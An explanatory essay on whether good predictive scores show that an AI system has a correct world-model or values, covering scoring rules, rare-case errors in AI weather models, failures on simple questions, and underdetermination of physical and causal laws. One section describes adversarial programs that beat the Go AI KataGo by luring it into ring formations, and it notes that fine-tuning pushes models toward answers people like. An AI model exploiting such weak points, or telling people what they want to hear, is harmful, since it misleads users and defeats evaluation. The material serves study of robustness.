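# Does predictive accuracy guarantee correct values or world-models in advanced AI?

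## What it means for a system to predict well and still be wrong

Predictive accuracy is how well a system's stated probabilities match what happens, averaged over a stated set of cases. Developers build modern AI systems largely by training them to predict, and by late 2026 the best of these systems forecast political and economic events about as well as expert human forecasters. People often trust a system with decisions because it has a good record, so it matters for AI safety whether such a record shows that the system has a true picture of the world, or good values. Philosophers of science have long argued over the closely related question of how far a theory's successful predictions support the claim that it is true.

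### Training and scoring a predictor

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns in two phases, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) outlines. In pre-training, developers give the model the opening of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in future. In fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more common. This kind of fine-tuning trains the model for approval and only incidentally for prediction, so the chatbot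 people use is no longer a pure predictor.

Pre-training lowers log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave "Louisiana" a probability of 0.8 and "Louisiana" came next, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the model had given it only 0.01, the loss would have been about 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero.

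Forecasters of yes-or-no events more often use the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the mean of (o − p)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

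Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score when it reports the probabilities it believes. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster that believes the chance of rain is q and reports p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p = q. If q is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25. Proper scoring rules therefore give a forecaster a reason to report the probabilities it believes, but they don't guarantee that those probabilities are accurate.

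Developers also use these scores directly as training rewards. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models on 7,076 questions drawn from news events and tested them on another 965. The model trained on the Brier score reached 0.165 on the test questions. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, but only 28.5% of the test questions came out "yes", so answering 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204 without any knowledge of the individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, includes a base-rate comparison for this reason.

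A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases, but a calibrated forecaster may not know which events are more likely than others. Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 30% every time, is perfectly calibrated, and gets a Brier score of 0.21. Another says 50% for 50 of the events, of which 25 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.17 because she can tell likelier events from less likely ones. Murphy's 1973 partition of the Brier score separates this ability from calibration. In it, the score equals the uncertainty of the questions, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling cases apart. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this partition to AI forecasters.

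Calibration is also an average, so it can be good overall even when forecasts in some areas are poor. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

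For a trained system, the first average that matters is its loss over the training distribution, the mix of cases it learned from. A case unlike any of these is out of distribution, and a low training loss does not directly guarantee a good prediction there. The system's prediction for such a case depends on its world-model, its internal account of what exists and how it behaves. A model might complete "New Orleans is in" correctly because the phrase is common, or because it has something like a map of the United States. The difference shows up only on questions that the common phrases do not cover. Philosophers call it underdetermination when no available observation would reveal such a difference.

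### Right predictions, right beliefs, right values

Imagine an eighteenth-century wrecker whose tide table predicts high water to within minutes. He thinks the sea rises because a giant beneath it breathes in, so he is wrong about what causes the tides. He also uses the table to lure ships onto the rocks, and no improvement in its accuracy would make that less immoral.

His values could be wrong in two ways. He may see nothing wrong in drowning sailors. That would be an error of moral judgement, which is a person's or system's view of what is right or wrong, whether or not it acts on that view. Or he may know that drowning them is wrong and want the cargo anyway, in which case his moral judgement is sound and the fault lies in his final goals, the things he pursues for their own sake. An AI system could likewise answer every ethics question correctly and still pursue something else. The orthogonality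 thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, is about goals and doesn't address moral judgement.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realists hold that the truth of moral claims depends on attitudes or conventions, that all moral claims are false, or that moral claims cannot be true or false. For a realist, a system can be mistaken about morality as it can about chemistry. An anti-realist who wants to call a system's moral view wrong has to name a standard, such as the considered values of the people the system affects.

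Good predictors can make very different kinds of errors. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI then solved one. This does not show that the forecast was wrong, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. A run of misses in the same direction is better evidence, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found one when he checked 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public, so their skill did not carry over to AI.

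A model can also be wrong about a single fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on synthetic documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. One wrong oven temperature hardly changes a model's average accuracy over everything it can predict, but it matters to someone who asks the model to program an oven.

An error in a metaphysical assumption is harder to detect. Two systems might make opposite assumptions about whether humans have free will and still assign the same probability to every vote and purchase. Herrmann and Levinstein list "humans have free will" among the claims that researchers cannot use to test a model's accuracy, because the correct answer is not settled.

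Accurate predictions also don't show that a system's moral views are correct. A system that holds that a farmed fish's pain does not matter could still accurately forecast next year's fish harvest, and could forecast to the percentage point how many people would tell a pollster that fish pain matters. Polling people would test the second forecast, but would not settle whether the respondents are right.

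### What it means for an AI system to have a belief

The claim that an AI system has beliefs needs some defence. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), the easiest argument for it is that models seem to know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. But people also learn things from a dictionary, and hardly anyone would say that the dictionary knows them. Even a system whose internal states represent the world might lack beliefs, since not every representation is a belief. A supposition, for example, represents the world as being some way, but it is not mistaken if the world is otherwise.

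Some sceptics go further and hold that a language model cannot know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the aim of a system's training with the means by which the system meets it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. This is a good reply to the claim that a model cannot know anything, but it doesn't show that a model tracks the truth where truth makes no difference to its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open whether current models have anything worth calling beliefs.

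Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes representationalists, who take a belief to be an internal state that stands for some part of the world, from dispositionalists, who define it by how the believer behaves. To judge what a system believes, researchers in practice look at what it says, what it acts on, and what its internal states encode.

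A system's statements are the weakest evidence, because fine-tuning shapes a model's answers towards what people like to hear. Experimenters can give humans a reason to reveal their beliefs by offering bets, or by paying for forecasts according to the Brier score. A language model cannot collect the money, and nobody knows whether it would want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose examining the model's internals, often with a probe. A probe is a small separate program that receives only the model's internal activations while it processes a sentence, and learns to sort true sentences from false ones.

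Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did very well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that matched truth on the original sentences but not on the new ones. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask for more than accuracy on settled questions before they call a representation belief-like. It should also be coherent, so that rewording a claim does not change the verdict; it should work the same way across subjects; and the model should use it in producing its output. Even a representation that meets these conditions might track scientific consensus rather than truth. On questions settled enough to test with, the true sentences are also the ones the scientific community accepts, so a test built from them cannot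 show which of the two the model tracks.

Slocum and colleagues checked whether their altered models used the implanted fact in related work, such as code for a smart oven, whether the models kept to it when challenged, and whether internal activations for the falsehood resembled those for true statements. The cake model mostly passed. A model they had trained to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity was less consistent. It used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. There may be no single answer to what that model believes. It is safer to report what each kind of evidence suggests, and to say without qualification that a system believes something only when its statements, behaviour and internal activations agree.

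### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. Some questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events; others are generated automatically from databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that GPT-4.5, then the leading model, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction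 platforms.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for that comparison in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to account for the time since. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute is comparing AI systems with a fixed record of past human performance. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

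Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus escape the objection, because ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. Typical questions in spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The organisers pool the ten best bots into a team and score it against the pooled Pros, with zero meaning equal accuracy and negative numbers meaning that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores to date:

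| Season | Bot team against Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer difference is far too small to count as a human win (p = 0.935). The best individual humans still lead. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, though Metaculus reported that nine of the ten had done so in the spring.

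It is fair to say that AI systems match expert humans on questions that can be stated clearly and checked within months. This is less clear for related kinds of question, such as conditional ones (if this party wins, how likely is a market crash?). Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on plain ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

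### Three strengths of the inference

Suppose a system predicts accurately on a stated set of ordinary cases. Its accuracy might guarantee that it is right about something outside that set, but one possible system that predicts just as well and is wrong there would refute this claim. Or accuracy might make correctness more likely, so that among the systems developers actually build, the accurate ones are more often right outside the set too. Counterexamples alone cannot refute this second claim, which depends on how training works and on how the outside matter relates to the cases the system learned from. Or accuracy might merely permit correctness, leaving error as probable as it was before the system's record was known.

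Predictive accuracy may be evidence against some kinds of error but not others. A good record of predicting Tesla deliveries could be fair evidence that a system is right about oven temperatures, but no evidence that it is right about whether a fish's pain matters.

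## Errors on rare and unprecedented cases

A system can have an excellent average score and still be badly wrong about rare cases. Whether it is wrong about a particular one depends on how often that case came up in training and whether what the system learned from common cases carries over to it.

### What a rare error adds to the average

Even a perfect forecaster has some log loss, because nobody can be sure of the outcome of an event whose true probability is 0.7. Excess loss is the amount that a system's errors add to that minimum.

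Sort the cases that a system faces into kinds. For one kind, let f be the fraction of all cases that belong to it, q the correct probability of the event, and p the probability that the system gives. The expected excess for each case of that kind is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. The system's average excess loss is the sum of f × D over all the kinds, so an error counts in proportion to how often the occasion for it arises.

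Suppose a kind of case occurs once in a million, and the system assigns a probability of 0.01 to an outcome whose correct probability is 0.99. The excess loss D on that case is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). This is a very large error on a single case, but it adds only 0.0000045 to the average. A change that lowered the excess on ordinary cases by 0.001 would have an effect about 220 times as large, so training would favour that change even if it caused the error. If the system assigned a probability of one in a billion instead of 0.01, D would rise to about 20 nats, but the average would still go up by only 0.00002.

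Testing may not reveal the error either, because a random test of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing no case of this kind.

The same sum gives a guarantee for common kinds of case. None of its terms is negative, so D for any one kind cannot exceed the average excess divided by f. If the average excess is 0.001 nats, D is at most 0.01 for a kind that makes up a tenth of all cases, and by Pinsker's inequality the system's probability must be within about 7 percentage points of the correct one. For the one-in-a-million kind, the limit on D is 1,000 nats, which rules out almost nothing. Lowering the average excess tightens every limit, but it would have to fall enormously before the limits for the rarest kinds ruled out much.

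None of this shows that a real system will get rare cases wrong. Over a trillion training cases, a one-in-a-million kind of case appears about a million times, and each appearance pushes the system's parameters towards the right answer. A system with spare capacity can learn the rare kind without getting worse at the ordinary ones. With only a million training cases, there is a 37% chance that the rare kind never appears. If it never appears, it adds nothing to the training loss, so nothing corrects a wrong answer on it. The system may still get it right if the common cases taught it something that applies. Weather researchers have tested this by removing rare cases from the training data.

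### Cyclones deleted from the training data

Traditional weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead. They make longer forecasts by repeating this step. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 versions of one such model, FourCastNet. They trained five versions on each of five training sets, starting from different random parameters.

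One training set contained all the data from 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues made a second set, "noTC", by removing every snapshot in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all those of Categories 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they made a third set by removing the same amount at random but keeping the strong storms. They tested the models on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category, from 2018 to 2023.

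The versions trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, but they failed on intensity. The other versions forecast most of the strengthening, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Those trained without strong storms forecast pressures barely below 980 hectopascals, while a Category 5 storm goes below 970. If a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output marked the forecast as unreliable.

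When events are rare but present in the data, developers can give them extra weight in the training loss. Sun and colleagues point out that this does nothing for events that are absent. Those events contribute zero to the sum above, whatever their weight. Sun and colleagues think a more promising approach is to generate strong artificial storms with a physics-based model and add them to the training data.

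Some learning did carry over between oceans. The last two training sets left out strong tropical storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The versions trained on them did much better on storms in the omitted region than versions trained without any strong tropical storms, and for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms they matched the versions trained on everything. All the training sets also contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types.

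Even the versions that forecast intensity well did not fully capture the physics of a cyclone. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces from the rotation of the wind and the Earth. The forecasts of every version the researchers checked, including those trained on all the data, failed to maintain this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre.

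The researchers chose FourCastNet, an early model, partly because retraining it took little compute. They expect other AI weather models to share its weakness because those models learn in the same way, but they did not test any.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three newer AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They did not retrain the AI models. They defined a record as a temperature or wind speed beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately.

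Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, a physics-based model. But HRES was more accurate on heat, cold and wind records at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and this error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models cannot properly extrapolate, and that their forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, which the equations in a physics-based model do not have.

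Two groups challenged this conclusion in October 2026. They mainly objected that the AI models and HRES were producing different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to give the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 43°C and an 80% chance of reaching 38°C. The best forecast by squared error is 39°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, that forecast is four degrees too low, even though the forecaster had the chances exactly right. HRES gives one simulated future, so it will sometimes show 43°C. A forecaster who says 43°C every time would look perfect on the record days but be far worse overall, with a mean squared error of 20, compared with 4 for the 39°C forecast. Judging forecasters only on events that turned out to be extreme is a trap that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

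Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma, so they repeated one comparison using only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better. They also argued that AI models which forecast probabilities would probably have the same difficulty, because they learn from the same data.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested that prediction for heat. It compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. An ensemble is a set of several dozen simulated futures, and the share in which an event happens serves as its probability. On record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles had Brier scores 24% and 21% better than the physics ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the heat records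 that occurred were hotter than any member of the physics ensemble had forecast, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext2. In London in July 2022, the temperature was higher than every physics member had forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

The miss rates are more striking than the Brier scores but are weaker evidence. They too count only occasions when a record fell, so an ensemble with very widely spread members would miss few records while raising many false alarms, which the Brier score penalises. A routine statistical correction also reduced the physics ensemble's misses to between 9 and 16%, so most of those misses came from errors that forecasters can correct without replacing the physics. The corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores than the AI ensembles.

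The size of the AI lead depends on the data used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational analysis. Only about half of the heat records in ERA5 are also records in that analysis, and when they used ERA5 instead, the AI lead shrank and in some comparisons disappeared. The AI ensembles led again when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were higher than every AI member's forecast, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble.

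The single-number AI forecasts contain more information about extremes than is apparent from their raw values. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) took forecasts from the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and from HRES, and converted them all into probabilities using the same statistical method. GraphCast and Fuxi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

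In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) scored four AI weather ensembles at thresholds increasingly far beyond the local record, using a proper score that counts only the part of a forecast beyond the threshold. Two days ahead, the AI advantage over the physics ensemble on heat grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at two standard deviations of local variability beyond it. The advantage on wind was less consistent, and the small GenCast-mini was worse than the physics ensemble throughout.

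Much of the AI ensembles' growing advantage on heat came from days when no record was broken. At the furthest threshold, the physics ensemble forecast heat that extreme about eight times too often, so the AI ensembles gained a lot by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases where such heat did occur, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics ensemble, though the sample is small and neighbouring cells may have recorded the same heatwave. But when cold broke the record by the same margin, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics ensemble.

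Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the deterministic models for 2020. On temperature records, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the researchers measured every error against ERA5, but larger errors when they used the operational analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors in both comparisons. They add that even an ideal forecast of the average would fall further short as the observed extremes get larger, so the pattern that Zhang and colleagues took for a soft cap does not by itself show that a cap exists.

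*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) also examines cyclones, but with models whose training data included strong ones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

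One possible reason is that ERA5 itself understates the winds in cyclones. The AI models' storms resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on more detailed data. If that is the cause, the models accurately learned data that were wrong, and fitting ERA5 more closely would not help. Averages can also hide differences between models. Chalumeau and colleagues report that GenCast and another AI model, FourCastNet 3, had almost the same accuracy over the whole globe, but GenCast was clearly better around cyclones, which occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations.

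AI models can forecast record-breaking heat, though at least some have trouble with record-breaking wind. But a local record need not be new to a model trained on global data. The London heat of 2022 was unprecedented in London, but the training data contained many hotter days elsewhere. The record studies therefore deal largely with extremes that lie within the range of the data as a whole. Sun and colleagues found transfer between oceans, which gives a reason to expect AI models to cope with such extremes. Their main experiment, however, tested a kind of event that had no close counterpart anywhere in the data. None of the replies repeated that experiment on a newer model, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on forecasting such events.

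### Rare positions in the game of Go

In a game, unlike in weather forecasting, an opponent can deliberately look for a model's weak points. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. Its neural network learns from games against itself to predict good moves and the chance of winning from each position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

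The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, yet it lost to amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a threat that amateurs easily learn to recognise. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

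KataGo's developer suggested in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that the program learned rings of this kind poorly because they rarely occur in self-play, leaving it too little data. A second weakness, the "gift" attack, involves a rule against repeating earlier positions, and the exact version of that rule matters in fewer than 0.1% of positions. In the sum above, f was tiny for both weaknesses, so they added almost nothing to KataGo's training loss. But an attacker who knows about them can bring them about in nearly every game, so low frequency in training doesn't protect a system when someone else chooses the cases it faces.

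Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to defend the Go program KataGo against ring attacks. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the training games from positions with rings. The improved KataGo defended well against the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker that used larger rings won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. For the second defence, the researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The last attacker won 42% of games at the same level of search. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% when the defender searched less. The third defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different design, but ring attacks beat that too.

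Human players see the rings in all these attacks as variations on one idea. The defended programs learned to handle the versions in their training games but still lost to rings that differed in size or in the stones inside. A network may have to learn separately many cases that a person would treat as one. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the likely cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore such positions.

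Later in 2024, *ResTNet* combined two network designs to improve how the program processes the whole board. The known ring attacker had an average success rate of about 70%, which the new design reduced but did not eliminate. This is modest progress, because earlier defences that held against known attackers had failed against new ones. All these results are for programs of 2022 to 2024 that learned one game by self-play, whereas language models learn from a far wider range of material.

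### Simple questions that leading models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the language models of late 2026 for simple failures. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, based on ones that some recent model had got wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with a first question and three variants that change the names, order or layout.

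The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter standard, a model passed a group of four questions only if it answered every question correctly on all four tries. The same five models passed 85.8% of the groups on average. Small differences between models on single tries became large under this standard. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points under the stricter standard.

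Requiring a model to be right 16 times in a row inevitably lowers its score. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so it would have passed about 70% of the groups if its errors had been random. It passed 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Giving it four tries at a question instead of one raised its chance of getting at least one right answer from 97.8% to only 97.9%. Asking such a model again will seldom expose a mistake, because the model will usually repeat it. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half came from answers that varied between tries.

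Comparing the answer with a second model's may not reveal the mistake either, because different models can make the same one. In one group of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, though all 18 made only 11 errors in total on the other three. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that AI weather models also tended to be wrong about the same events.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. More reasoning hardly helped with these. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the stricter measure from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

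In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise in the question. The frequency-weighted sum plausibly explains the puzzle errors. Text that looks like a famous riddle nearly always is that riddle, so ignoring possible alterations adds very little to a model's training loss.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the first questions in each group right, a lower score than the leading models achieved on a single try. But people and models had trouble with different tasks. In the larger pool from which the researchers chose questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve. Counting objects and reading text in images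 were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. How easy a question seems to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get it right.

Newer models did considerably better, even though the researchers had finished writing the questions before most of the 18 models came out. Claude Fable 5.1 met the stricter standard for 49.7% of the groups and Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%. OpenAI's best models scored higher, with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra still failed to give 16 right answers for about one group in 13.

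## Different world-models that make the same predictions

Training cannot correct an error in a world-model if the error doesn't change the model's predictions for any of the data, though it can correct errors on rare cases that turn up often enough. If two world-models give every observation the same probability, they get the same score under any scoring rule, and no learner, however capable, can use those observations to choose between them. Several theorems give the conditions under which this underdetermination arises and the kind of evidence that removes it.

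### Two force laws with the same orbit

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) starts with an object that circles a fixed centre. Under one law, the centre's pull weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity. Under the other, the pull grows in proportion to the distance, like that of a stretched spring. In suitable units, both laws give an inward acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1. Moving in a circle of radius r at speed v requires an inward acceleration of v²/r, so an object that starts at distance 1 with a sideways speed of 1 will follow the same circle under either law. The two laws predict the same position at every moment, so a perfect recording of a million orbits would fit both equally well, along with any other law that gives the same pull at that distance.

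The two laws predict different motion if the object is instead released from rest at distance 2. Its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law. Yuan and Liu calculate how often an experimenter would pick the wrong law using a noisy sensor that reads the distance shortly after release. The error rate is about 25% after one release and about 0.3% after 16 releases, but it stays at 50% after any number of circular orbits.

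A model trained only on the orbit will still make a prediction about the release, and that prediction depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some explanations rather than others that fit the data equally well. The prediction may be right, but the model's accuracy on the orbit is no evidence that it is.

Yuan and Liu prove a lower limit on the error when two candidate laws give the same readings in every experiment the apparatus permits. If the laws are a distance d apart, any single answer must be at least d/2 from one of them, so its worst-case squared error is at least d²/4. More data or a larger model does not lower this limit.

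Their condition for recovering a law is that, for every pair of rival laws, some permitted experiment can tell them apart. If so, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the true law, whichever it is, by running enough experiments. If the condition fails for even one pair, no number of experiments is enough. The result assumes that small changes in the law make small changes in the readings, and that the set of candidate laws is compact, which means roughly that a finite list of them can approximate all the others to any chosen precision. The release from distance 2 meets the condition when there are only two candidates, but would not be enough if there were a third that matched one of them in both experiments.

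Two laws that make different predictions can still take many trials to tell apart. To reduce the chance of choosing the wrong law to 1%, an experimenter who measures the distance at time 0.2 after the release needs 179 releases, while one who measures it at time 0.6 needs three. If the object starts from rest at a distance of about 1.03, however, both laws predict the same distance at time 0.6, so repeating that measurement can't distinguish them.

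Some different world-models make the same predictions in every experiment of a given kind. Yuan and Liu describe a machine whose response to a control has an unknown strength, g. A sensor reports the machine's position multiplied by an unknown number, c. If the machine always starts from zero, the readings depend only on c × g, so a strong machine with a weak sensor gives the same readings as a weak machine with a strong sensor, however the experimenter uses the control. A learner could predict every reading perfectly without knowing how far the machine moves. To learn that, it needs readings at a known position other than zero.

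### Cause and effect

The same problem arises for causes. Suppose X and Y are fair coins that agree 90% of the time. X may cause Y, with X an ordinary toss that Y copies nine times out of ten. Y may cause X in the same way, or a hidden factor may set both coins without either affecting the other. In all three cases, both coins show heads 45% of the time, both show tails 45% of the time, and they differ the other 10%.

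The three accounts disagree about interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as opposed to observing the value it happens to take.

| Account | Chance that Y is 1, having seen X = 1 | Chance that Y is 1, having set X to 1 | Chance that X is 1, having set Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden factor sets both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

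Suppose Y causes X, but a forecaster believes X causes Y. Its excess log loss is zero while it only observes the coins. Once someone starts setting X to 1, the forecaster still gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.9, but the correct probability is 0.5. Its excess loss then averages 0.51 nats per prediction.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which this kind of mistake would kill patients. In the hospital's records, 74% of patients who take a certain drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. These are the right figures to use for forecasting survival from the records. But only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug looks good in the records because doctors give it mainly to patients with a particular symptom. Only people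 with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom, and most of them would survive anyway.

A lack of correlation doesn't rule out a causal effect either. In another of their examples, patients recover equally often with and without a treatment. These records fit a model in which the treatment does nothing as well as they fit one in which giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

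Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result about such cases, called the causal hierarchy theorem. They describe the world with a structural causal model, which consists of a rule for computing each variable from other variables and background factors, and probabilities for the background factors. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions about the world into three layers. The first layer covers what to expect on seeing something, the second what to expect on doing something, and the third counterfactuals, or what would have happened if things had gone differently. According to the theorem, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one layer do not determine all the answers at the layer above.

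"Almost every" here means that the exceptions have measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception, just as a random point on a line segment has zero probability of landing exactly on the midpoint. Exceptions do exist between the second and third layers. For example, if Y always copies X, observations and experiments together determine every counterfactual about the two.

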